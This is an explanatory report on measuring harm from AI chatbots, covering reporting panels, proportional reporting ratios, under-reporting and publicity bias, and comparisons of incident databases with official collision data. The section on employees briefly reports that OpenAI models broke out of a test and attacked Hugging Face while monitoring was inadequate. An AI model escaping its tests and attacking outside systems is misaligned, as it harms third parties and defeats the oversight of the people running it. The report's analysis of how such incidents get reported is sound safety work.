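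Privacy also affects data quality. The Danish search could find only what patients had chosen to tell their clinicians. If patients learn that software scans their notes for chatbot use, some will probably stop mentioning their use, and the count will fall even if harm has not.

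## Voluntary reports from users, employees and the public

People who hide their chatbot use from a doctor may still describe it in a voluntary report. These reports can also come from people no clinic would see, such as an engineer who knows that nobody is properly monitoring a test. But how much an agency can learn from these reports depends heavily on whether it also hears from people who have nothing to report.

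### Weekly panels and spontaneous reports

Influenzanet in Europe and FluTracking in Australia each ask the same volunteers the same questions every week. Most have no symptoms, and counting them makes it possible to calculate the share of volunteers who are ill. FluTracking grew from about 400 volunteers in 2006 to nearly 5,000 in 2008, and now has tens of thousands in Australia and New Zealand.

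The official estimate of H1N1 cases in England in 2009 relied on people who contacted health services. *Using an online survey of healthcare-seeking behaviour to estimate the magnitude and severity of the 2009 H1N1v influenza epidemic in England* (Brooks-Pollock, Tilston and colleagues, 2011) corrected that estimate with data from Influenzanet's UK panel on what share of members with flu-like symptoms had sought medical attention. The share fell from 43% to 32% over the epidemic, so the official count missed more of the autumn wave than of the summer one. The corrected estimate was 1.1 million cases, over 40% more than the earlier one. A similar panel for AI harms could measure what share of people harmed by a chatbot ever tell a clinician, which can't be learned by searching clinical notes.

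Spontaneous reporting systems receive a report only when someone suspects harm. The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) and the UK's Yellow Card scheme, which covers medicines as well as vaccines, both accept reports from patients and health workers. VAERS received about 30,000 reports a year before the COVID-19 pandemic. In July 1999, 15 reports of intussusception, a type of bowel obstruction, led the CDC to recommend suspending a new rotavirus vaccine, and later studies confirmed the link. These were enough because intussusception is rare and has a clear diagnosis, and most of the cases began within a week of a dose. A delusion that develops over three months of chatbot use would be much harder to recognise from 15 reports.

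Panels are a reasonable way to track common harms, such as bad financial advice or unwanted sexual messages, but a poor way to find rare ones, such as deaths. In a panel of 10,000 chatbot users, about 100 would report a problem that affects 1% of users a week, which could be enough to detect a rise to 1.5% within a week. A harm that affects one user in 10,000 would produce about one report a week, and it might take two months to detect that the rate had doubled.

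It would also have trouble detecting delusions, since people who don't recognise their delusions would answer that nothing was wrong, or stop answering. Organisers could ask each volunteer to name a relative who would answer a few questions too. Organisers would also have to watch for people who join because something has just happened to them, which is why influenza researchers often discard a volunteer's first report.

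### Finding a signal without a denominator

Spontaneous reports come without a denominator, so drug regulators compare them with other reports. Suppose, in an invented example, that an agency has 4,500 complaints about chatbots:

| | Mention delusions | Other complaints | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chatbot | 30 | 470 | 500 |
| All other chatbots | 40 | 3,960 | 4,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio divides the share of reports that mention delusions for one product by the same share for the others:

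Proportional reporting ratio = (30 / 500) / (40 / 4,000) = 6% / 1% = 6

The number of other complaints substitutes for the unknown number of users. If the chatbot had ten times as many users, it should receive about ten times as many complaints of every kind, so the 6% would stay the same.

The ratio is less reliable when the counts are small. Its uncertainty comes from the standard error of its natural logarithm:

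Standard error = √(1/30 − 1/500 + 1/40 − 1/4,000) = 0.237

This gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3.8 to 9.5. If the chatbot had only 50 reports and three mentioned delusions, the ratio would still be 6, but the interval would run from 1.9 to 19.

*Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation from spontaneous adverse drug reaction reports* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) tested the method on Yellow Card data for 15 new drugs. A drug and reaction counted as a signal if they had at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared value (a measure of how far the counts depart from chance) of at least 4. Of the 481 signals found, about 70% were known side effects, 13% probably came from the illness being treated, and 17% needed further investigation. Applied to AI, the method could similarly mistake users' existing problems for harms caused by a chatbot,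 because lonely or unwell people may be more likely to choose a companion chatbot.

A chatbot with a ratio of 6 is not necessarily six times as dangerous as the others. Suppose the chatbot in the example has 30 million users and the others have 40 million between them. Each group then has one report of delusions per million users. The ratio is 6 only because users of the other chatbots complain six times as often overall, perhaps about confusing subscriptions.

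The ratio can also hide a harm that all the products share. If every company's chatbot became more flattering, and mentions of delusions rose to 240 of the 4,000 reports about the others, the ratio would fall to 1. Analysts therefore need to track the raw counts too. They also need to remove duplicates. If the 30 reports described only ten events, each reported by a user, a mother and a psychiatrist, the chatbot would have ten mentions in 480 distinct events, and a ratio of about 2.

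The ratio depends heavily on the comparison group. Few people confide in a homework app, so including homework apps among the "other chatbots" would make any companion product look bad. It would be fairer to compare companion products with each other. Even then, the ratio is mostly useful as a reason to read the 30 reports.

### Where people report AI harms now

Anyone can submit to the AI Incident Database, but submissions are usually news articles about a harm and seldom the submitter's own account. Internal and volunteer editors review and index each submission and group articles about the same event. By September 2023 the database held 2,813 reports on 547 incidents (Dixon and Frase, 2024, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*). That is about five articles per incident, so a proportional reporting ratio calculated from articles would mostly measure which stories interested news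 editors. In September 2026 the newest incident on the database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page was number 1697 and the newest report was number 7977, although the totals may differ.

The editors check whether an article belongs in the database and signal doubt with words such as "reportedly" and "allegedly" in entry titles, but they can't interview the victim. Recent entries also suggest that submissions cluster. Two of them, added within days of each other, concern police officers who used a network of licence-plate readers to track women they knew. One case was new, but the article about the other dated from 2022. Someone may have searched for similar stories, which is useful for research but would look like a surge on a chart of submissions by date.

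The Human Line Project collects accounts from the people affected, including the 185 that Morrin and colleagues analysed. It had around 200 members in January 2026, according to Michigan Public (2026). Allan Brooks, whose transcripts Adler analysed, helped to found it and is now a moderator. Another moderator, James, got in touch after he read about Brooks in The New York Times. News coverage probably brings in more people who recognise themselves in stories about delusions than people whose experience was different. By March 2026 the project had collected stories from 22 countries, including reports of 15 suicides and 90 hospitalisations, according to a Guardian article that Stephen quotes.

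It is unclear how far the project verifies these stories. The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* describes Brooks spending part of his week triaging new members, but this triage is meant to help people, not to confirm cases. Chat logs are easier to check than memories. Tech Policy Press' *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health* reports that researchers used logs from the project in a study of nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people. They found evidence that user and chatbot both contributed to the delusions, and that the chatbot kept them going over time. Logs from 19 people can show in great detail what such conversations look like, but not how common they are.

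An earlier project, RegretsReporter, came closer to a panel. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, released this browser extension in 2020 to let people flag YouTube videos they regretted watching. Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021) reports that 37,380 people volunteered and 1,662 of them sent in 3,362 reports. Research assistants reviewed the videos and judged that about 12% should not have been on YouTube or should not have been recommended.

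Recommendations had led to 71% of the regretted videos, close to the roughly 70% of all viewing that YouTube had attributed to recommendations in 2018. Comparing recommended videos with searched ones is more useful, because volunteers were 40% more likely to regret a recommended video than one they had searched for.

In Mozilla's second study, *Does This Button Work?* (2022), the extension automatically recorded more than 500 million recommendations shown to 22,722 volunteers, so the data did not depend on people reporting anything. Mozilla randomly assigned the volunteers different buttons for rejecting a video. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, compared with 12% for "dislike". Researchers could build a similar extension for chatbots, with a button to flag harmful replies and an automatic count of all replies, to calculate the share that volunteers flag.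 Volunteers would have to accept much more intrusion, because a conversation with a chatbot usually reveals more than a list of videos does.

Most people who have a problem with a product never contact a database or a researcher. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a European poll in which 81% of consumers with a product problem had reported it to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and 10% to a government agency. Chatbot companies are therefore likely to hold the largest collections of user reports, such as Brooks's complaint to OpenAI. Wei and Heim add that some developers have no channel for reporting harm, and that existing forms do not always record what the harm was.

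### Employees as observers

Employees can report hazards that produce no data. Months before OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said no extra security measures followed, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times story carried by Business Standard. An automated monitor would probably not have raised this concern, because the employees were warning that the monitoring itself was inadequate.

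OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri answered that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns (杨, 2026, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*). He also acknowledged that OpenAI needed to improve faster. The company's explanation of its recent incidents partly supports the two employees. It told Fried and Sabin (2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*) that it had lacked sufficient security controls to catch the incidents and that its models had advanced faster than it predicted.

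The two emails look prescient partly because people search for old warnings after a disaster. OpenAI's staff may have sent dozens of others about dangers that never materialised, which would have made these two harder for an executive to pick out. To estimate how often employee warnings prove correct, a company would have to log each one when it arrives and record what happened later.

Some warnings are also too broad to confirm or refute. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who said staff had raised security concerns with leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's launch. One complaint was that anyone with access to the company's code could see technical details of many unrelated projects. In October 2026 US authorities charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room,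 and several former employees said they were not surprised. That case is little evidence either way on whether too many people could read the code. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted repositories and invests heavily in security. According to one of AsiaOne's sources, the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August.

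Since September 2026, any OpenAI employee has been able to flag a suspected incident for the company's safety and alignment teams to review. Employees who disagree with a decision not to disclose an incident can appeal to senior leadership. This is better than sending an email with no set procedure for handling it. However, the two employees had already written to top executives, and their warning went no further. An appeal would offer more protection if it could ultimately go to someone outside the company.

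### The October dismissals

About two weeks after announcing that procedure, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three members of its safety staff. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*.

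Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on 8 October with *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They deny that they leaked a story about a less monitorable model or dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They argue that OpenAI was still writing its rules for the investigation while the work was under way. If conduct that was normal one month becomes grounds for dismissal the next, they write, everyone else has to guess what is allowed. They ask OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with external safety organisations.

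They give different accounts of why OpenAI fired them. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that the problem was how he communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Wang says she was told it was for accessing an executive's email. She says she had been given access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

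OpenAI disputes this. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and described a breach of trust, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, with a number of clear violations, but gave no specifics. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation.

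The dismissals could discourage reporting whichever account is right, because other employees know as little about the reasons as the public does. If staff believe Wang's account, that she lost her job after promptly reporting her own mistake, they have a reason to keep quiet about theirs. The evidence of a chilling effect so far is the three researchers' description of how former colleagues feel. OpenAI could test for one by comparing the number of incidents staff flagged before and after the dismissals, although the flagging procedure was only weeks old and its use would have been changing anyway.

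People also take different risks depending on how they speak up. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition calling for the industry to pace its development of advanced AI. Signing with hundreds of others is fairly safe, but reporting on an experiment that six people worked on is not, even if the form doesn't ask for a name, because few people could have written the report.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities or to a manager. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. But the law concerns catastrophic risks, broadly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.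 An employee who finds that a chatbot is making a few hundred users ill would probably have to rely on other laws for protection.

### Designing a system that people will use

Wei and Heim reviewed reporting systems in nine US industries and identified seven design choices. The right-hand column applies them to one possible system, a public form for reporting harm from chatbots.

| Design choice | Options | For a public form on chatbot harm |
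|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning or accountability | Learning |
| Who submits and receives reports | Users, victims, third parties, employees, companies, governments | Users and relatives, reporting to a body that does not regulate AI |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety, with security flaws passed to specialists |
| Level of risk | Hazards, situations, near misses or harm events | Near misses and harm events |
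| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, with an anonymous option |
| Action afterwards | Information sharing, disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Share reports without names, and publish counts |

Whether a reporting system is meant for learning or for punishment affects most of its other design choices. A pilot who might be fined for admitting a mistake will probably not admit it, so few systems try to do both. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) solved this problem by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, run its Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes identifying details, and with certain exceptions the FAA cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

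The railways copied aviation's confidential reporting system with much less success. NASA also runs the railway system, but only 23 of about 800 US railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Confidentiality and a neutral host were evidently not enough. The FAA had involved the aviation industry from the start, and it runs some of its other voluntary programmes with labour unions, which barely exist in AI. AI companies also compete intensely and may not want to reveal technical details. A public form could at least start without their agreement, since users don't need a company's permission to describe what happened to them.

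In a confidential system, the agency knows who sent a report but does not reveal it, whereas in an anonymous system even the agency doesn't know. Wei and Heim found that fear of reprisal or damage to their reputation is a main reason people don't report, and that it persists even when reports are anonymous. Anonymity also makes follow-up harder, as it does with health records, but here a reference number can solve much of the problem by letting the person log in later and answer questions without giving a name.

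Legal protection also affects people's willingness to report. In one survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if courts could not obtain the report. Chatbot users may also worry about courts obtaining their reports. The man in Shah and Morrin's case, for example, would have had to mention his drug use to give a truthful account.

A long form collects better information from fewer people. In another invented example, suppose 1,000 people open a form. If it has 40 questions, 200 people finish it and 180 of them give enough detail to investigate. If it has five, 600 finish it, but still only 180 give enough detail. The agency can then contact the other 420 people who finished the short form. If a third of them answer its follow-up questions, the short form produces 320 usable reports in total.

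The short form should therefore ask what happened, when, with which product and to whom, and whether the agency may get in touch. It should also cover near misses, because a user who nearly followed dangerous advice can describe the same fault as one who did. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, and less than 1% caused major harm.

Feedback gives people a reason to report again. NASA's aviation safety reporting system regularly sends information about hazards back to the industry. Brooks got no comparable feedback from OpenAI's support team. Even a short reply could be useful, such as one telling the person that eleven others had described the same problem and that the agency had asked the company about it.

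### Mandatory reports and the supply chain

Dixon and Frase, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argue that no single type of reporting is adequate. They propose combining mandatory reports from organisations, voluntary reports from individuals and groups, and citizen reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs. All three would follow a common set of minimum requirements, and an independent agency would investigate the most significant incidents. They base this partly on healthcare, where reliance on voluntary reporting left incidents unreported and produced data that analysts couldn't compare.

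Mandates can produce many reports. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that device manufacturers, which must report by law, submit 90% of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's central database. But a mandate covers only the incidents the law defines. Some US states exempted thefts of encrypted data from their breach notification rules, and companies then failed to report thefts in which the encryption key was stolen too. Reports from victims could have exposed that gap.

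Smaller groups of reporters can also add information about events an agency already knows about. Air traffic staff submit 7% of the reports in the FAA's database of wildlife collisions and add details to another 7% submitted by others. With AI, a user might describe the harm in one report, and the company might identify the model version in another.

*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) recommends collecting reports from across the deployment supply chain, because developers of open-weight models often can't observe incidents. The paper responds to New York's RAISE Act, which covers developers of models that take large amounts of money and computing power to train. By early 2026, developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents, many of which could browse the web or control a computer. Harm from these tools may depend more on what the agent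 has permission to do than on the size of the model.

Suppose a small firm builds a bookkeeping agent on an open-weight model and rents servers to run it, and the agent pays a forged invoice. The customer notices the missing money, the firm has the agent's log, and the server company knows which of its other clients run the same software. The model's developer knows none of this, so if only the developer has to report, the incident goes unreported. If the other three can also report, the agency needs a shared incident number so that it doesn't count one forged invoice three times.

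Matias and Zhang also warn that the RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting. They recommend infrastructure that makes reporting easier, and strong standards on conflicts of interest. Easier reporting should help most with small firms, which may have no safety staff, but it will do less for a company that fears a lawsuit. In the United States, 22 federal agencies impose at least 45 cybersecurity reporting requirements, some of which overlap. The Coast Guard's National Response Center is a better model, because it takes a single report of an oil spill or a railway accident and forwards it to the right agency.

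### False and machine-written reports

Making a form easier to fill in also makes it easier to abuse. People can file reports to push the proportional reporting ratio up or down. In the example with a ratio of 6, a rival who filed 100 invented reports of delusions would raise it to about 22. Someone who wanted to protect the chatbot could file 2,500 trivial complaints about it. The 30 real reports of delusions would then be 1% of its 3,000 reports, and the ratio would fall to 1. The second attack is harder to notice because the complaints can all be minor and true.

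Computer security teams already receive machine-written reports. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer software curl, wrote in July 2025 that about 20% of that year's vulnerability reports were worthless AI-generated text, and that only about 5% of all reports described a real flaw. The project stopped paying for reports in January 2026. An agency that doesn't pay for reports removes one motive for false ones, but grudges and lawsuits would remain as motives.

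Checking the evidence in reports makes more sense than rejecting every report that sounds machine-written, because many people now use a chatbot to write difficult letters, and some of them will be reporting harm from a chatbot. The agency could ask for a shared chat link instead of a screenshot, or phone a random sample of people who submitted reports. It could also limit how many reports one account can send, and calculate its ratios with and without the reports it could not verify.

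Strict screening can also lead to valid reports being dismissed. Independent security researchers told The New York Times that they had found flaws that let them read OpenAI employees' internal communications, and others that would have exposed users' chat logs. They said that OpenAI at first disregarded their reports. OpenAI says that it acts promptly on vulnerabilities that researchers submit. If a detailed report from a specialist can be wrongly dismissed, so can one from a frightened parent who doesn't know the name of the model. An agency could estimate how often this happens by having someone reread a random sample of each month's rejected reports.

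## Measuring and correcting reporting bias

An agency that rereads its rejected reports can find mistakes in its own screening, but it learns nothing about harms that nobody reported. In medicine, the large majority of harms usually go unreported. The unreported share also differs between groups and changes over time, so reports can rise while harm stays the same or falls.

### Three reasons for a doubling of reports

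The expected number of reports is a product of three factors:

Expected reports = exposure × harm rate × probability of reporting

Suppose 10 million people use a chatbot in a month, it harms one user in 10,000, and 5% of those harmed report it. That gives 1,000 people harmed and 50 reports. The table uses invented figures to show four ways to reach 100 reports.

| What changed | Users | Harm rate | Chance of reporting | People harmed | Reports |
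|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 1,000 | 50 |
| More people use the chatbot | 20 million | 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 2,000 | 100 |
| An update makes it more harmful | 10 million | 1 in 5,000 | 5% | 2,000 | 100 |
| A documentary prompts people to report | 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 100 |
| Use and publicity grow, but the chatbot gets safer | 20 million | 1 in 20,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 100 |

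Reports of harm from an AI model can increase because more people use it, because an update made it more harmful, or because users became more willing to report. Only the harmful update is a reason to withdraw the model, and the number of reports alone can't show whether there was one. An analyst who knows how two of these factors changed can work out the third. *Why are there deadly drugs?* gives an example in which only one was known. Reports of serious drug reactions to the US Food and Drug Administration rose 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005, four times as fast as outpatient prescriptions. Prescriptions must therefore have grown by about 40%, which leaves a 1.9-fold increase that may reflect more dangerous drugs, doctors' greater willingness to report, or both.

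Two opposing trends may be changing the probability that an AI harm is reported. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for insuring AI agents, public attention brings more submissions to the AI Incident Database, while individual failures become less newsworthy as AI becomes routine, and the second effect is probably much stronger. Counts from other sources also depend on more than the number of harms. A company that spends more on detecting misuse will find more of it, and the number of lawsuits depends partly on lawyers' interest.

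### How much goes unreported in medicine

The best-known estimate of under-reporting comes from *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006), which reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. In these studies, researchers looked intensively for drug reactions, for example by monitoring hospital patients, and then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%.

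Multiplying every count by the same number is unreliable because reporting rates vary. The multiplier is about 17 if 6% of cases are reported, but about 6 if 18% are and 50 if 2% are. Suppose two chatbots have equal numbers of users, and one has 60 reports of delusions and the other 30. If the reporting rate for each could be anywhere from 2% to 18%, the first has between 333 and 3,000 cases and the second between 167 and 1,500. The second could therefore have more than four times as many cases as the first, despite having half as many reports.

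A small change in under-reporting also has a large effect on the count. If the missing share falls from 94% to 88%, reports double.

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) proposes the E-value as one way to judge whether such biases could explain a result. For a risk ratio RR, the E-value is RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)), which is 3.4 when one product appears twice as risky as another. A hidden factor would have to raise both exposure and harm at least 3.4-fold to explain the whole difference. The E-value is too reassuring for reporting bias, because a product whose users are twice as likely to report harm would produce the same ratio with no difference in actual harm.

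Even severe reactions often go unreported. Hazell and Shakir found that median under-reporting in general practice was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones, but in hospitals it was 95% even for serious reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which the national programme received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes. At one Australian centre, by contrast, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report.

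*Comparison of hospital episodes with ‘drug‐induced’ disorders* (Barrow, Waller and Wise, 2006) compared Yellow Card reports with English hospital records for twenty types of reaction and found a similarly wide range, with the number of reports between 0% and 130% of the number in hospital records. A figure above 100% means that the hospital records were incomplete too, so an agency can't treat them as a true count when correcting its reports.

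Clinicians under-report adverse drug reactions partly because they do not recognise them. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland and Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives* surveyed 132 health professionals, of whom 55 had never reported a reaction. Of those 55, 78% said they would have reported one if they had noticed it. Of the 77 who had reported before, only 51% said they always did so. Reminders might help those who have reported before, but those who have never reported need training in what to look for. Most clinicians who see a patient with a chatbot-related delusion probably also need training to recognise it.

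Clinicians also blame products for harm they did not cause. *GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events* describes a trial of the diabetes drug albiglutide in which investigators who did not know which patients had received the drug judged five deaths to be related to treatment. Three of the five patients had received a placebo. A psychiatrist who attributes a delusion to a chatbot has no placebo group to reveal such mistakes. Correcting only for unreported cases may therefore overstate the harm.

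### Publicity effects

*Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* lists several distortions that drug safety researchers have named. The notoriety effect is an increase in reports of a reaction once people have heard of it, and the spillover effect is an accompanying increase in reports for similar drugs. The Weber effect is a burst of reports soon after a drug reaches the market, followed by a decline.

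All three biases could affect reports of AI harms. News stories about ChatGPT and delusions might bring in more reports of delusions involving ChatGPT, and then more involving its competitors. The Weber effect would be a particular problem because companies release new models every few months. A model in its first month could look worse than one that has been out for a year, even if both were equally harmful. Comparing the two models' first months would be fairer.

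Publicity can push an incident count in the wrong direction. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and the company suspended its operations. According to Abraham and colleagues, Cruise's collisions in California's official records fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. Yet the AI Incident Database recorded somewhat more autonomous-vehicle incidents in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before it, because media coverage had increased. The rise was not statistically significant, but an analyst who relied on the database would not have seen that a major source of collisions was gone.

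Abraham and colleagues tried to correct for publicity in their study of 296 deepfake incidents by including Google searches for "deepfake" in a statistical model. A rise of one standard deviation in searches was associated with 88% more incidents, although chance could explain this (p = 0.121). The correction may also remove real harm from the estimate, since people search for deepfakes more when there are more of them.

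The study's measure of exposure matters just as much. Nobody knows how many people make deepfakes, so the study used the number of stars on eight deepfake tools on the software site GitHub, with older stars counting for less. From February to September 2025 the database recorded 13.2 incidents a month, the most of any period, but the adjusted risk was back near its long-run average because the tools had gained so many stars. If many of those stars came from people who never made a deepfake, the adjustment hides an increase in harm.

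### Which people and harms go missing

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a public database. Someone has to be able to detect the harm and recognise AI as the cause. A record has to exist, and it has to reach a person who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition. If each filter lets through 70% of cases, 12% get into the database. If each lets through half, 1.6% do.

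A chatbot response that shocks an American user and goes viral passes all six easily. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. The loss to each person is small, nobody can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone has identified the problem.

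The people who submit reports also influence which incidents a database records. Mengesha and colleagues counted 123 named contributors who had sent in 4,932 of the AI Incident Database's 5,866 submissions, or 84%. Most of them submit incidents they happen to read about. If two or three of the busiest lost interest, the number of submissions could fall noticeably even if the amount of harm stayed the same.

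*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, warns that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) found 1,331 incidents involving children in three public repositories. Journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms described all of them, and none included a child's own account. According to the study, dependence on a chatbot and gradual emotional harm are under-counted because they rarely produce an event that such people would notice.

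Few victims of fraud tell the authorities, even when they know they have lost money. Mengesha and colleagues cite surveys from 2005 to 2017 in which about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a US consumer organisation. That implies about 20 victims for every complaint. Even if that figure still holds, it is an average, and it would not apply equally to a retired engineer and to someone who fears that contact with the police could lead to deportation. Multiplying reports by 20 also cannot correct for a group that sends none, because the estimate for that group would still be zero.

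### Testing an incident database against mandatory reports

Autonomous vehicles are a rare case in which reporting bias can be measured directly. California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year, and penalizes companies that don't. Abraham and colleagues compared these collision reports with the autonomous-vehicle entries in the AI Incident Database, which come mainly from the media. They say the two sources overlap for 85 months, but the dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74.

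The database recorded at most four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The two monthly counts were only weakly correlated (r = 0.123), with one accounting for 1.5% of the variation in the other. Allowing for a two-month reporting delay raised the correlation to 0.199, but it was not statistically significant at any delay up to six months.

They then used software to assign each month to one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated", based on the level and trend of the counts. The phases are meant to guide policy, so that rare harms are monitored and growing ones are investigated. The two sources gave the same phase in 13 of the 85 months (15.3%).

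Some of that agreement is luck. If one source puts 30% of months in a phase and the other puts 20% there, they will coincide on that phase in about 6% of months even if they are unrelated. Adding this up over all the phases gave an expected agreement of 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the sources did better than that, as a share of how much better they could have done:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

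Kappa = (15.3% − 9.7%) / (100% − 9.7%) = 0.062

A kappa of 0.062 means almost no agreement beyond chance, but much of the disagreement comes from one phase. The database had no incidents in 46 of the months, so the software labeled them "no evidenced occurrence". It never gave that phase to California's collision data, so those months could not match. In the other 39 months, the sources agreed 13 times (33%), compared with roughly 21% expected by chance. This gives a kappa of about 0.15, which is still poor.

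The comparison is also a little unfair, because the database includes incidents outside California and software faults that caused no collision, while many of the collisions were too minor for the news. Counts between zero and four are noisy, so even an unbiased sample of collisions would follow the official series only loosely. But anyone who used the database to decide when autonomous vehicles were becoming more dangerous would have done little better than guessing.

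Incident counts are easier to interpret alongside miles driven. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the database recorded 39 incidents against 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly count was flat while the rate per mile declined. Abraham and colleagues take this to mean that growing use, not growing risk, explains the number of incidents. They may be right, but the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.274).

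### Whether experts can recover what the statistics miss

Abraham and colleagues conclude in their abstract that "expert reading of the same data recovers regime boundaries the statistics miss". The experts were Abraham and colleagues themselves. They concentrated on California and excluded Tesla's cars, which had human supervision. They then read the database's reports for signs that deployment had changed, and picked out Waymo's first incident in February 2016, a Cruise crash in June 2022 and the Cruise incident of October 2023. They say two of these identify the most important changes in the official collision data.

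The dates give this claim little support. Software had found five changes in California's data, in April 2020, February 2021, December 2021, August 2023 and November 2024. The experts matched two of them, but the Cruise crash of June 2022 came six months after the nearest change, and the incident of October 2023 came two months after. When the same software analysed the incident database alone, it also matched two, February 2021 and November 2024, both in the correct month. The experts' matches could also easily be luck, because about three-quarters of the months in the period lie within six months of one of the five changes.

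Hindsight is also a problem, because Cruise's suspension was one of the best-known events in the industry and someone reading the reports in 2026 already knows that it mattered. Abraham and colleagues avoided using the companies' safety reports. They also acknowledge that from their reading they can detect changes in how many cars are on the road, but not in how safe each car is, since they assume that developers rarely make their cars more dangerous.

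A fair test would give outside experts only the entries available up to a certain month and ask them to name the phase before seeing the collision data. Repeating this for many months would show whether experts beat the software and whether they agree with each other. Nobody has yet shown that they beat it, but it seems quite likely, because a person who reads that a company has stopped operating knows that its collisions will stop too.

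### Estimating exposure and harm separately

Mengesha and colleagues start from their question template, SORT (subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe), then estimate exposure and harm separately. In their main case, the subject is conversations between US users and chatbots, and the opportunity is a user seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is a chatbot encouraging suicidal thoughts or self-harm or failing to discourage them, and the timeframe is a calendar year.

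The evidence for each estimate is graded in four tiers. The first tier is direct measurements, such as official crash reports. The second is estimates pieced together from partial sources, and the third is ranges suggested by experts. In the fourth, the analyst gives no estimate because the experts cannot agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100. The weaker of the two estimates determines the confidence in the result.

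The self-harm case is in the second tier:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Total harm rose, with 1.6 million more harmful conversations, but harm per conversation fell. Mengesha and colleagues call this trajectory "Mitigating", which can sound like good news even though total harm increased. A trajectory is "Escalating" when exposure and harm per exposure both rise, "Receding" when both fall, and "Concentrating" when fewer people are exposed but they fare worse.

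News-based databases would have been little use for these estimates. The OECD monitor had 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three cases, involving four people, remained after Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general articles. In the AI Incident Database, the count for 2025 rose to between 10,014 and 110,025, largely because two entries described broad patterns rather than individual events.

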